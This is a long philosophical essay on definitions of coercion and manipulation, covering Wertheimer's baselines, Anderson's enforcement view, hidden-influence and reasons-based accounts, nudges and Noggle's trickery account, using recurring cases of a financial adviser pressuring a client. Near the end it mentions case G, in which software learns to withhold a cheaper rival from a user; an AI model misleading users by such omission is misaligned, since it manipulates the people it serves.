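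Some defenders of a moral baseline reply that the threatened act need only be of a kind that normally wrongs people. Shooting someone is such an act, so on this view the officer does coerce the gunman, but justifiably. Wertheimer is also more flexible than the objection suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thinks several baselines are useful, depending on what is at issue. Kiener says that those who want a definition free of moral judgements often admit they cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates consent or excuses wrongdoing.

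A threat can count as coercion in one of these uses of the word but not in another. Suppose someone threatens to break your windows unless you kill a stranger. He wrongs you by making the threat, but it would not excuse the killing. The same threat would not necessarily invalidate a contract you signed because of it, since you might have had other ways to escape the threat or get compensation afterwards. Mitchell Berman concludes that no single conception of coercion covers all these contexts. If he is right, the officer and the robber can both be coercing people in the sense relevant to describing what they do, even if only the robber's victim has a complaint.

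Blackmail is harder for Wertheimer to explain. Suppose the client's secret is a fraud that the adviser has a right to report. Reporting it would not make her worse off than she ought to be, so his promise of silence looks like an offer of something she has no right to. Some theorists reply that a threat to do something legitimate becomes illegitimate when the threatener ties it to an unrelated demand. Stephen White argues that the threatener makes his target responsible for whether he carries out the threat, a responsibility she should not have to bear. Both replies are plausible, but they find the fault in the connection between the act and the demand, and comparing the client's situation with a baseline would not reveal that fault.

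### Anderson's enforcement approach

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that most philosophers since Nozick, including Wertheimer, mistakenly focus on how a threat puts pressure on the target's will instead of focusing on the coercer. Anderson returns to an older view that he finds in J. R. Lucas, who in 1966 called imprisonment the paradigm of coercion. On this view, a coercer creates or draws on a difference in power that lets him broadly prevent someone from acting, for example by killing, injuring or confining them. He may use this power directly or threaten to use it.

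Anderson's account therefore counts handcuffing someone as coercion, while Nozick's does not because the handcuffed person has not chosen to comply with anything. On Anderson's account, a law against murder is also coercive even if its punishment deters nobody.

Anderson had already criticised Nozick in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008). He observed that a child with a water pistol can meet all the conditions Nozick places on the coercer, since the child can make a threat, intend it to work and believe that it will. Nozick can distinguish the child from a robber only by how the victim responds. Anderson wants to explain why the victim responds to the robber, which requires knowing what the robber can do.

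He illustrates this with Smith, who demands $50 from Jones and threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer. Nozick would ask whether Jones thinks paying will make the damage less likely. Anderson also asks why Jones can't lock the car in a garage, retaliate or rely on the police, and what Smith would gain by carrying out the threat after Jones refused. If Jones could easily protect the car and paid anyway, we might reasonably deny that Smith coerced him. The same questions are useful in case E. Once the client has left, revealing her secret will not get the adviser a renewal, and it could ruin his reputation. His threat is more credible if he is spiteful, or if he expects other clients to hear what happens to those who leave.

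Anderson's approach does not need a baseline to handle the rescuer case. He imagines someone trapped in a deep hole when only one person at the top can help. That person has great power over her, but it matters a lot whether he found her there or dug the hole and pushed her in. By the same reasoning, a man who demands payment to rescue a drowning swimmer may be exploiting her, but he is not coercing her unless he is responsible for her being in the water.

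One objection is that people can coerce by bluffing. A robber with an imitation gun has no power to shoot anyone. Anderson replies that the bluff works only because other robbers have had real guns and used them. The bluffer free-rides on their reputation, and if too many robbers bluffed, people would stop giving in.

Blackmail is a problem for Anderson too, because the adviser in case E cannot physically stop his client from leaving and can only make her suffer for it. Anderson's response depends on what the secret is. If she belongs to a persecuted minority, exposure could endanger her or make it impossible for her to function in society, and the threat resembles his central cases. If she is hiding something bad that she did, she gave the blackmailer his power herself, and Anderson considers this a different and arguably less important matter. This seems too quick, because a client who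 is hiding an affair may be just as cornered as one who is hiding her ancestry, and her signature on the renewal seems no better as evidence of consent.

Wertheimer's test is therefore more useful for deciding whether the renewal should bind her. Anderson's approach is more useful when control does not come in separate proposals. The adviser in case F, who isolates his client and monitors her spending, could limit what she can do without making a threat that meets Nozick's conditions, as often happens in coercive control.

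### Changing the options or changing the decision

Joseph Raz distinguishes coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation).

In case E, the threat to reveal the secret lowers the value of leaving from 10 to −10, and the client correctly judges that she would now do better to stay. In case B, leaving could still be worth 10 because of the cheaper rival, but she doesn't know about the rival and might value leaving at only 3. She stays in both cases, but the blackmailer has made her options worse, while the adviser in case B has caused her to misjudge options that haven't changed.

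Bluffs are hard to classify as either coercion or manipulation. If the adviser only pretends to know a secret, leaving is still worth 10, although the client believes it is worth −10. Nozick would say that he coerces her, but he has changed her beliefs rather than the value of leaving. A defender of Raz could answer that a bluff is both coercive and manipulative, and give up the idea that the two exclude each other.

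Emotional blackmail, such as Irving's hint that he will sulk or end the friendship if Tonya does Y, raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the adviser and his client are friends, and he tells her he will end the friendship if she leaves. If the friendship is worth 7 to her, the value of leaving falls from 10 to 3, and she is right to stay. He has changed her options, as a coercer would. But he has probably not coerced her by Wertheimer's test, since nobody has a right to another person's friendship, and he lacks the power that Anderson looks for.

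Now suppose the friendship is worth only 2 to her. Leaving is still worth 8, twice as much as staying, but he makes her feel so guilty about hurting him that she cannot bring herself to go. This fits Raz's description of manipulation. Real emotional blackmail probably often combines the two, since someone who says "you would be ending our friendship" is both making the loss of the friendship a consequence of leaving and telling her that the loss would be her fault.

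The version in which she values the friendship at 7 is the more serious problem for Raz, because she reasons without error. If the adviser is still manipulating her, manipulation can work entirely by changing a person's options. Raz's defenders could deny that this is manipulation and call it non-coercive pressure. They would then have to classify the daily calls in case D, where a client who gives in may have judged accurately that another year of the contract is better than another month of calls.

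## Manipulation as hidden influence or interference with reasoning

Raz writes that manipulation "perverts" the way a person reaches decisions, but he does not say how. The manipulator might bypass the target's deliberation, influence her in a way she cannot see, or make her deliberate worse than she otherwise would. A single trick can do all three at once, but the three accounts differ on the adviser who openly makes his client feel guilty (case C), the adviser who calls every day (case D), and a surgeon who picks the more encouraging of two true statistics.

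### Going round deliberation

Subliminal advertising is the usual example. If a cinema flashed the words "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice, and people then bought a Coke without thinking about it, this would clearly be manipulation. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, people almost certainly exaggerate the power of subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning, so the clearest examples are largely imaginary.

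The philosopher Eric Cave uses the term "motive manipulation" for influence that acts on a person's unconscious motives rather than their conscious "concerns". In Cave's example, which Gorin discusses in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), two people are on their way to a play that one of them has grudgingly agreed to see. Halfway there, the reluctant one deliberately sets off his companion's compulsive urge to check the stove, so that they turn back and miss the opening.

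Cave does not claim that all manipulation works like this, and manipulation would be very rare if it did. None of Irving's ten tactics bypasses Tonya's deliberation so completely, and nothing the adviser does bypasses the client's to that extent. The client in case C feels guilty and takes the feeling into account, while the client in case D considers whether it is worth holding out.

Gorin argues that manipulation can even depend on the target's reasoning. He imagines Jones, a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones is very sceptical about God and the Bible, but he regularly quotes Scripture when promoting his policies. The voters infer that he is like them, which, by their own values, is a reason to vote for him. Jones seems to have manipulated them, yet his plan would fail with voters who could not draw that inference.

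On a weaker version of the bypassing account, the manipulator only has to add something non-rational to the target's deliberation. This covers case C if the adviser's hurt feelings have no bearing on whether the contract is worth renewing. But it also covers many kinds of influence that seem innocent. A smoker may learn nothing new from a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, but the photograph is not obviously manipulative. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine being treated the same way, which is partly an appeal to feeling. The account would also count the candidate who dresses up for an interview as a manipulator.

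Defenders could reply that some emotions are part of reasoning well, such as fear in response to lung cancer. They would then have to say which emotional appeals belong to good reasoning and which are manipulative, which is very close to the question the definition was supposed to answer. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that a belief or emotion is not necessarily suspect just because it arose without reasoning. For example, people do not usually fall in love by weighing evidence.

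### Hidden influence

On another view, the target may deliberate as much as she likes, but she does not know what is influencing her. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested a version of this in 1981. The most influential recent one comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, who define manipulation as hidden influence. More fully, to manipulate someone is to engage in "intentionally and covertly influencing" her decision-making "by targeting and exploiting" her "decision-making vulnerabilities". This gives three conditions:

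1. The influencer intends to influence the target's decision.
2. The influence is covert, meaning that she is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it if she tried to understand what was affecting her decision.
3. The influencer targets and exploits weaknesses in how she makes decisions.

The weakness may be one that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or it may be personal. A bank that advertised high-interest loans to people it knew were financially desperate would be exploiting a personal weakness. Deception is one way to influence people covertly. In Susser and colleagues' example, someone who wants a partner to clean the house falsely says that the partner's mother is coming to visit. A manipulator can also influence a target's desires and emotions without creating a false belief, as long as the target does not notice the influence.

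This account gives better answers about the lung photograph and the interview clothes. A smoker can see the photograph and easily work out why it is there, and interviewers know that candidates dress up. Neither influence is hidden, so neither is manipulation. The account also explains what Jones did wrong, since his voters know that he wants their votes but not that he chooses his quotations purely for effect. The weakness he exploits is less clear, because preferring a candidate who shares one's values is not obviously a flaw in reasoning. Since Susser and colleagues count deception as a kind of manipulation, they presumably have to accept that being open to a false signal is a sufficient weakness.

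Whether the influence in Case B, where the adviser leaves out a cheaper rival, counts as hidden depends on what "easily" means. If the client could find the rival with one internet search, she could soon learn of the omission. But she would first have to suspect that something was missing. Susser and colleagues ask what she would find if she tried to understand her own decision, and someone doing this will probably examine the reasons she has heard before looking for ones she hasn't.

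Guilt trips and nagging are the main difficulty for this view. Susser and colleagues reply that in most such cases the manipulator is probably trying to hide his strategy and failing. Someone who often tempts people openly may deserve to be called manipulative because he often attempts manipulation, but strictly speaking he succeeds only when his target is unaware of it. They draw the line here because people can usually notice an influence and allow for it, which is why they don't feel constantly manipulated even though they are subject to countless influences. Once the client knows that her adviser is trying to make her feel guilty, she can take that into account.

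The reply does not fit case C, in which the adviser does not try to hide anything. It also assumes that people can control an influence once they notice it. Jongepier and Klenk, following Anne Barnhill, object that we can be fully aware that someone is manipulating us into feeling guilty and still feel guilty and act on it. Nagging fits even less well, because the adviser's daily calls work only if the client notices them.

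Jongepier and Klenk suggest some replies for defenders of the account. Defenders could say that open guilt trips are coercion. But the adviser in case C threatens nothing, so this would use "coercion" much more broadly than usual. Defenders could also distinguish two kinds of awareness. A person might know in the abstract that a website is manipulating her but, while absorbed in it, lack the kind of awareness that would help her resist. This reply is more promising for case C, since guilt can feel like a perception of what one owes someone even when one knows where the guilt came from. It helps little with case D, which involves no such feeling.

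### Hidden intentions

A different response is that the manipulator hides his intention, even if his influence is obvious. The philosopher Radim Belohrad writes that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". Iago, who destroys Othello while posing as his friend, is a clear example. The adviser in case B is another, if he presents himself as helping his client to choose. Jones also fits, because he appears to quote the Bible out of conviction.

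The nagging adviser does not fit the view that manipulation is hidden influence, since his client knows exactly what the adviser wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same point about a teenager who nags for a new phone and about adolescents who press a friend to smoke.

The political theorist Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions. On his definition, they use methods that "obscure and render deniable" what they intend. This fits hints and insinuations, which people often choose because they can disown them later. But a teenager who has asked for the same phone every day for a month can't plausibly deny his intentions, so the definition excludes this kind of nagging even when it works.

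Whitfield also requires that the manipulator try to get the target to do something other than what he thinks she already wants or intends. Suppose the client in case B already intends to renew, and the adviser hides the rival only to make sure she doesn't change her mind. His conduct is the same as before, but Whitfield's definition no longer seems to cover it. This is strange because some political propaganda aims only to keep people as they are.

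### Making deliberation worse

A third group of theorists holds that manipulators harm their targets' deliberation, whether or not the targets notice. Jason Hanna defines manipulation, or at least some types of it, as the intentional use of non-rational means that affect "the target's deliberation for the worse". In a 2025 paper quoted in the encyclopedia entry, Massimo Renzo says that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, to make them "fall short".

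Manipulation can make someone respond badly to reasons in two ways, which *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo, 2021) illustrates with a policy against workplace discrimination. Someone might play on a colleague's insecurity to make him oppose the policy, so that he fails to do what he has reason to do. Or someone might persuade him to support it only to impress the boss, so that he does the right thing for the wrong reason.

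Renzo also thinks the manipulator must use the target's deliberation. You can stop a person acting on good reasons by hitting him on the head, but this is not manipulation. Tom Sawyer does manipulate his friends when he pretends to enjoy painting a fence until they decide for themselves that they would like to paint it. This view is the opposite of the bypassing account. If the "Drink Coke" message really worked without deliberation, it would not be manipulation in this sense. Renzo can answer this, because he limits his 2021 account to cases where the manipulator distorts someone's view of what she has reason to do. He treats the brainwashing of child soldiers, which implants new values, as a different phenomenon.

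On Hanna's definition, the effect of a health warning matters more than its method. A smoker who knows the risks but rarely thinks about them may judge them more accurately after seeing the warning's photograph. If so, whoever used the photograph has not manipulated her, though perhaps they have if it makes her think that one cigarette will kill her. The interview is harder to judge. An interviewer who takes a smart suit as evidence of reliability reasons slightly worse because of it, but if every other candidate wears one, old clothes might mislead her more.

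The interference view handles Case C well. If the guilt is out of proportion, it leads the client to give the adviser's feelings more weight than they deserve, even though she can see what he is doing. If she had promised to stay, the guilt might help her respond to a real reason. Case D depends on why she renews. The calls may exhaust her until she can no longer think properly about the contract, which would damage her deliberation. But if she renews because she has correctly judged that more calls would be worse, she is responding accurately to a reason the adviser created. Hanna's definition does not seem to cover this second possibility, and Renzo would have to say that avoiding phone calls is the wrong reason for renewing.

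Gorin disagrees with Hanna and Renzo about where the fault in manipulation lies. He defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" and adds that it need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. The manipulator cares whether a reason will work, not whether it is a good one, and will often use good reasons because they often work.

In one of Gorin's examples, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he unexpectedly has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if you later read about the plan in the man's journal, you could reasonably say that he had been manipulating you all along, although everything he told you was true and you had good reason to believe it.

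In another example, a candidate called Green cares only about global warming. She cannot win on that issue, so she uses polls to choose her other policies and argues for them persuasively. Once elected, she aggressively pursues the environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin supposes that the popular policies happen to be the right ones, so people who voted for her because of them had good reasons.

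An obvious objection is that Green's voters did not have all the relevant reasons, because they did not know what she cared about most. You were missing a reason too, since a person's intention to lie to you is a reason not to trust him. Gorin replies that this reason disappears if the would-be liar never gets to tell the lie. But you would surely have wanted to know about his plan while he still had it, and Renzo could say that concealing it kept you from responding to your reasons.

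Gorin's view also puts case A in doubt. If the adviser would have used false claims just as readily as the accurate ones he gives, he may be manipulating his client even though everything he tells her is true. Breakey's rational manipulator also says only true things, but he leaves out contrary evidence and sincerely believes his conclusion. The adviser in case A might leave out nothing important and have no opinion about whether the client should renew.

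### The surgeon's choice of words

Nudges are a good test of all these accounts, since they are usually mild and often well meant. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients survive a certain operation. A surgeon can describe this as a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. The two descriptions are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate. Psychologists call this a framing effect. The surgeon thinks the operation is best for her patient, so she says "90% survival".

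The surgeon does not bypass her patient's deliberation, because he thinks about the 90% survival rate she gives him. She may still be influencing him covertly. He can easily work out that 10% die, but he probably will not realise that he would have felt differently if she had put it that way. Susser and colleagues classify nudges by whether they are hidden, and whether they exploit a weakness in people's decision-making or help to correct it. Nutrition labels are not manipulative by this test, because they encourage people to stop and think. Putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, though Susser and colleagues allow that its benefits might justify it. The surgeon's wording seems more like the placement of the food than the nutrition labels.

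Whether a doctor's wording makes a patient's deliberation worse depends on the patient. Gorin describes a 90-year-old, Ms Jackson, who has at most six months to live and wants every treatment available. Her doctor has already decided not to treat one of her lesser ailments, which is curable, because he thinks treatment would be futile and the resources should go to somebody else. To avoid upsetting her, he says that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, and she "refuses" it as too risky. His wording has led her to a decision that conflicts with her values.

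Gorin also considers a severely depressed patient who cannot bring herself to make the choice that her considered judgement supports. A doctor might use a framing effect to help her make it. On Hanna's definition, this would not be manipulation if it improved her deliberation. Gorin thinks it would still be manipulation, but not wrong.

Defenders of nudging often say that some framing is unavoidable. A surgeon has to give either the survival rate or the mortality rate, and if she gives both, one must come first. Critics usually reply that this does not excuse manipulative framing, just as the inevitable bumping in a crowded subway car does not excuse a passenger who shoves his rival off the train.

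This reply defeats the general argument, but the surgeon is in a harder position than Jones. Jones can keep still and leave the bumping to chance. Once the surgeon knows about framing effects, she cannot choose a wording without knowing which way it will probably push her patient. The closest she can come to keeping still is to give both figures, and perhaps to vary which comes first. If she could easily do this but gives only the survival rate because she wants the patient to agree, she can no longer say that she had no choice. Like Jones when he shoves his rival, she is then using an unavoidable influence for her own purpose. Her act is not necessarily as wrong as his, since Jones harms his rival and she is trying to help her patient.

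In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) argues that nudging can be compatible with reasoning well. Parmer thinks this raises a separate worry, because the designers of nudges can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends.

### What happens when the influencer owns up

If hiddenness is essential to manipulation, disclosing the influence should remove the manipulation. Imagine that each influencer told the target exactly what he was doing:

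| Influence | What the influencer would admit | Would it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Case B | He was going to leave out a cheaper rival | Probably not, since she now knows about the rival |
| Jones and the Bible | He doubts what he is quoting | Probably not with most religious voters |
| The surgeon | She chose the survival rate because more patients then agree | Perhaps |
| Case C | He wants the client to feel guilty | Often, since she knew already |
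| Case D | He will keep calling until she renews | Yes, and perhaps better than before |

The hidden-influence account handles case B and Jones well, because what makes the influence seem manipulative in both is also what had to stay hidden for it to work. Case D is the clearest counterexample. The adviser announces that he will never stop, which gives his client more reason to give in, and few people who call nagging manipulative would stop calling it that because he was frank about it.

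The surgeon is the most interesting case because the answer depends on facts about psychology. Susser and colleagues say that people can take account of an influence once they know about it. If so, patients who hear her admission should be less affected by her wording. If her wording affects them as much as before, the account still implies that she has stopped manipulating them. A defender could accept this, but would struggle to maintain that hiddenness matters because it prevents people from allowing for an influence. Researchers can test directly whether disclosure weakens the effect, and experiments on disclosure by AI systems bear on the same question. In a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock (2019) similarly argued that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative online technology makes people less autonomous.

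In *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024), Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. Breakey's similar "sunlight test" is whether a strategy would still work if the target understood it. A hypothetical test depends only on what would happen if the influencer disclosed the influence, so it can count against someone, such as a surgeon, who never discloses it.

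Disclosure might also make an influence less objectionable without changing what kind of influence it is. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, says that a convincing ethical objection to a nudge is less likely when the nudge has legitimate ends and is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. But a policy can be open to public scrutiny without the patient being aware of it. A hospital could publish its policy of quoting survival rates, and voters could approve it, while a patient who hears the rate from a surgeon has never heard of the policy.

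### Which reasons count?

Hanna and Renzo avoid these problems about awareness, but "worse" and "fall short" need a standard. If manipulation interferes with a person's response to reasons, we have to know which reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several kinds, including subjective reasons, which depend on what the person already believes and values, and objective reasons, which apply to her whether or not she recognises them. It also lists prudential reasons, which concern her own interests, and moral reasons. The entry concludes that this approach is difficult to evaluate until someone settles which kinds of reasons are relevant.

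The choice of standard matters in Ms Jackson's case. By her own values she should insist on a treatment that 90% of patients survive, so by leading her to forgo it, the doctor has made her respond worse to her subjective reasons. But if she has a moral reason to leave scarce resources to someone who would benefit more, he has led her to do what that reason supports, and someone who judged only the decision by the moral standard would have no objection. Renzo could still object that she made the decision for the wrong reason, an inflated fear of the treatment.

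A subjective standard can exclude manipulators who exploit what their targets already believe. In another of Gorin's cases, Jacques believes in God and thinks that if God did not exist, his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. His reasoning may contain no mistake given his other beliefs, so by a subjective standard James has not interfered with it. Gorin considers the reply that Jacques did not have good reason to die and that James exploited his mistake in thinking he did, but this reply depends on an objective standard.

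An objective standard makes manipulation much harder to identify, because people disagree about what others have reason to do. They may also see manipulation wherever someone makes a choice they dislike. Sarah Skwire accused the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of this mistake. Their book *Phishing for Phools* describes many sales practices as manipulative, and she thought they had inferred manipulation from purchases they considered irrational. She also thought this showed contempt for people poorer than themselves.

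Moral reasons raise a further problem in the story of the captured terrorist. Irving plays on Tonya's emotions to get her to reveal where she hid the bomb, which she has overwhelming moral reason to do. If he makes her feel justified remorse, she may even do it for the right reason. He has improved her response to reasons by a moral standard but ruined it by the standard of her own aims. Those who say that he manipulated her could be judging by her aims, but then they would have to explain why it is not manipulation to talk someone out of a murder by making him feel sorry for the victim.

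## Manipulation as trickery, pressure or induced mistake

Making a would-be murderer feel sorry for his victim does not seem like manipulation, perhaps because he ought to feel sorry. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) builds a definition on this idea, known as the trickery account. On this account, beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and to manipulate someone is to try to make hers fall short of them. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer pushes her, not on his method. A mental state that falls short of its standard is called faulty, and the term also covers patterns of attention.

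### Three levers

Noggle pictures a manipulator operating a person's "psychological levers", of which the main ones are belief, desire and emotion.

A belief should be true, and someone making a decision should attend to all the true beliefs that are relevant to it and to no others. A liar tries to make his target believe something false, but Iago mostly manipulates Othello by directing his attention to things that are irrelevant. He drops hints and points to trivial things, such as a handkerchief that turns up in the wrong man's possession, until Othello is convinced that his wife is unfaithful. Leaving out something relevant also counts as manipulation, as when a charity does not mention how much of its income goes on large salaries and other overheads. So the account covers the adviser in case B, who leaves out the cheaper rival, if he thinks the rival is relevant to his client's decision.

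A person's desires should match her own beliefs about what she has most reason to do. Temptation makes them stop matching. Satan can tempt the fasting Christ without saying anything false, by reminding him that he could turn stones into bread. Conditioning can have the same effect. According to an old story, students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true, Skinner wanted to move without believing that he had any reason to.

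An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. If Mary has to cancel a picnic, Peter may reasonably be sad, but Paul manipulates him by trying to make him angry with her. In another of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may soon lay people off, hoping the anxiety will make her easier to bully. Her worry may be justified, but it is irrelevant to which family they should visit.

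The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies the account to gaslighting, which gives the target a faulty view of her own judgement, and to guilt trips, which make her feel undeserved or excessive guilt. Case C, in which the adviser makes his client feel guilty about leaving, can therefore be manipulation even though he hides nothing. This makes "trickery" a slightly misleading name for the account.

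The same methods can be innocent when the influencer uses them to correct someone's emotions or desires. If you describe starving children in vivid detail so that I will give their suffering the weight it deserves, you may be going beyond rational persuasion, but you are not manipulating me. A psychologist who uses conditioning to align a patient's desires with the patient's own beliefs is providing therapy. Noggle concludes that no list of techniques could define manipulation.

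### Lies, bad reasons and self-interest

On the trickery account, every lie is manipulation, because a lie is an attempt to produce a false belief. Cohen objects with an example in which a passer-by asks a grumpy man whether the street leads to the market. The man knows that it does, but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He has deceived the passer-by, but he has no plans for him and pays him no attention, whereas a manipulator has to understand his target well enough to use him.

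Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, also excludes lying, along with intimidation that simply overpowers someone's will. Barnhill admits that these exclusions may look ad hoc, but suggests that such common and distinctive kinds of behaviour have acquired names of their own. Noggle includes lies, arguing that it would be odd if someone could lie in an especially sneaky way, to get a person to do what she otherwise would not, without manipulating her. That is a good reason to include a swindler who poses as a police officer and asks a woman to withdraw her life savings, but not to include the grumpy man, who only wants to be left alone. A definition could cover lies meant to steer the listener's decisions and leave out other lies.

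Claudia Mills proposed a narrower account in 1995, on which a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", knowing that they are bad. Noggle objects that a tempter may not offer any reasons at all. Barnhill's counterexample is a seller who bakes cookies before showing people round her house, because the smell will make them more likely to buy it. She does not present the smell as a reason. The trickery account counts this as manipulation because a pleasant smell is a poor reason to buy a house. It also explains why a bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window is not manipulating anyone, since the smell is a good reason to buy a cookie.

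Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it still covers too much. In one of Barnhill's fictional cases, a political strategist tells President George W. Bush that invading Iraq will make him look tough and get him re-elected. The strategist knows that this is a terrible motive for a war, so by the strategist's own standard he is making the president's motives worse. Yet he seems to be advising the president, not manipulating him. In a contrasting case, a father who thinks his daughter's trip to Brazil is too expensive tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Both people misjudge how much their own interests matter, the president by giving them too much weight and the daughter too little, but only the daughter seems to have been manipulated.

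Barnhill therefore adds that the manipulator must make the target fall short in a way that is typically against her self-interest, or is likely to be in the circumstances. The word "typically" lets the definition cover a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. Taking the medicine is good for him, but being so easily swayed by flirtation is usually against a person's self-interest.

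The condition gives a plausible answer about the strategist, but a simpler explanation may be that he only tells the president something true about a goal the president already has. If he had spent months feeding the president's ambition until the president cared only about re-election, "manipulation" would seem a fair word for it, even if the ambition served the president well.

### Whose standard?

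The trickery account needs a standard for what people ought to believe, want and feel. Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, and Noggle doubts that there is always an objective answer. He chooses the influencer's standard, because under the target's standard an influencer who did not know what the target considered appropriate might manipulate her without realising it. On Noggle's view, someone who pushes you towards what he considers the right state of mind is not manipulating you, just as someone who says something false is not lying if he believes it.

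Noggle gives the example of an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat. If the eccentric also frightens his listeners with stories about scientists who hide the truth, he is, by his own standard, giving them true beliefs and an appropriate fear, so he is not manipulating them. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, by which the eccentric probably is manipulating them, since the beliefs are false and the fear is groundless. The two standards also disagree about a cynic who preaches something he considers nonsense but that happens to be true. The cynic manipulates his listeners by his own standard but not by the objective one.

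Noggle applies the same reasoning to a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears. Such a person may be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist, but Noggle says the vice is racism, not manipulation.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that if we judge influence by the influencer's own standard, we will miss some manipulators. In one example, a school principal talks down to a student from a group he considers inferior, to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly. He sincerely believes she ought to feel this way. A more extreme example is Egon, who thinks other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. By his standard, he can deceive people and play on their emotions as much as he likes without manipulating anyone, because he never moves them away from what he considers ideal. We would expect the reverse, since self-centred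 people seem especially likely to be manipulative.

Werner thinks the standard also counts innocent people as manipulators. Suppose the principal, out of professional habit, once treats the student with respect and helps her to learn, though he still thinks she would be better off uneducated. By his own standard, he is leading her astray. Noggle has a good reply to this example, because his definition requires an intention to lead someone astray. A man who helps out of habit doesn't intend this, even if he notices the effect.

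The influencer's standard is hard to apply. To know whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, we would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle accepts this and recommends that people examine their own intentions instead of relying on blame. Werner replies that the account gives even conscientious people too little guidance. Someone wondering what is best for another person could imagine being in her position with his own values or with hers, and the account does not tell him which to do.

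In a later paper, which Werner discusses, Noggle suggested using the influencer's standard to decide whether a person is guilty of manipulation, and an objective standard for public policy, such as whether to let doctors use nudges. Werner objects that this could leave the two uses of the word unconnected. That seems tolerable, because we already ask separately whether a salesman lied and whether what he said was misleading, and a regulator may care only about the second.

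Whether some earlier examples count as manipulation depends on which standard we use. In Breakey's example, Anna hides facts about fetal development from Bob because she thinks they would lead him to the wrong conclusion about abortion. If she believes the facts are irrelevant, she is moving him towards what she considers the right state of mind, so on Noggle's account she does not manipulate him. In case G, where software learns to leave out the cheaper rival without being told to, there may be nobody whose standard we could apply.

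An objective standard has problems too. Werner points out that two people might think carefully and agree that a certain attitude is right for one of them. If both were wrong, then under that standard the second person could be manipulating the first simply by encouraging the attitude.

### Manipulation without a faulty mental state

Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that many manipulators do not try to produce faulty mental states. For example, a man who cooks badly tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. He wants her to eat it, but he need not want her to believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. A politician makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents, whose anger is reasonable but drives undecided voters to him. A school cafeteria manager puts healthy food at eye level because she wants pupils to eat better, and any poor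 reason they have for choosing the salad is at most a side effect.

Defenders of the trickery account can answer the example of the politician by saying that he manipulates the voters and merely uses his opponents. The cafeteria manager is a harder case for them. Noggle's defenders distinguished what the principal intends from what he only foresees to explain why he does not manipulate his student by being helpful. The same distinction seems to imply that the manager does not manipulate anyone either. They can accept this, but then their account no longer covers one of the most debated examples of a manipulative nudge.

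They could also add more standards, such as a rule against letting insincere people influence you, and say that the politician's opponents broke it. Klenk replies that this is nearly circular, because it would define manipulation as getting someone to break a rule against being manipulated. Klenk's own view is that manipulators are careless about whether their influence reveals reasons to the target.

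In another of Cohen's examples, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, and then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity, but he would not have stopped in the street a minute earlier. Now his hand is in his pocket, his children are watching, and chocolate looks frivolous beside the beggar's need. The beggar has planned all of this, yet the father acts on his own values, and it is hard to find anything wrong with his beliefs or feelings. Similarly, Cohen argues that even when someone ought to feel guilty for doing wrong, another person can "rub it in" manipulatively. If Cohen is right, the adviser in case C could manipulate a client who really had broken a promise to him.

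### Manipulation as pressure

The husband who threatens to hurt himself puts pressure on his wife, as do people who nag or sulk. Some theorists start from such cases. In a 1986 book on informed consent, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes clear he will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that taking it is best, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the physician. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation and place it between rational persuasion and coercion.

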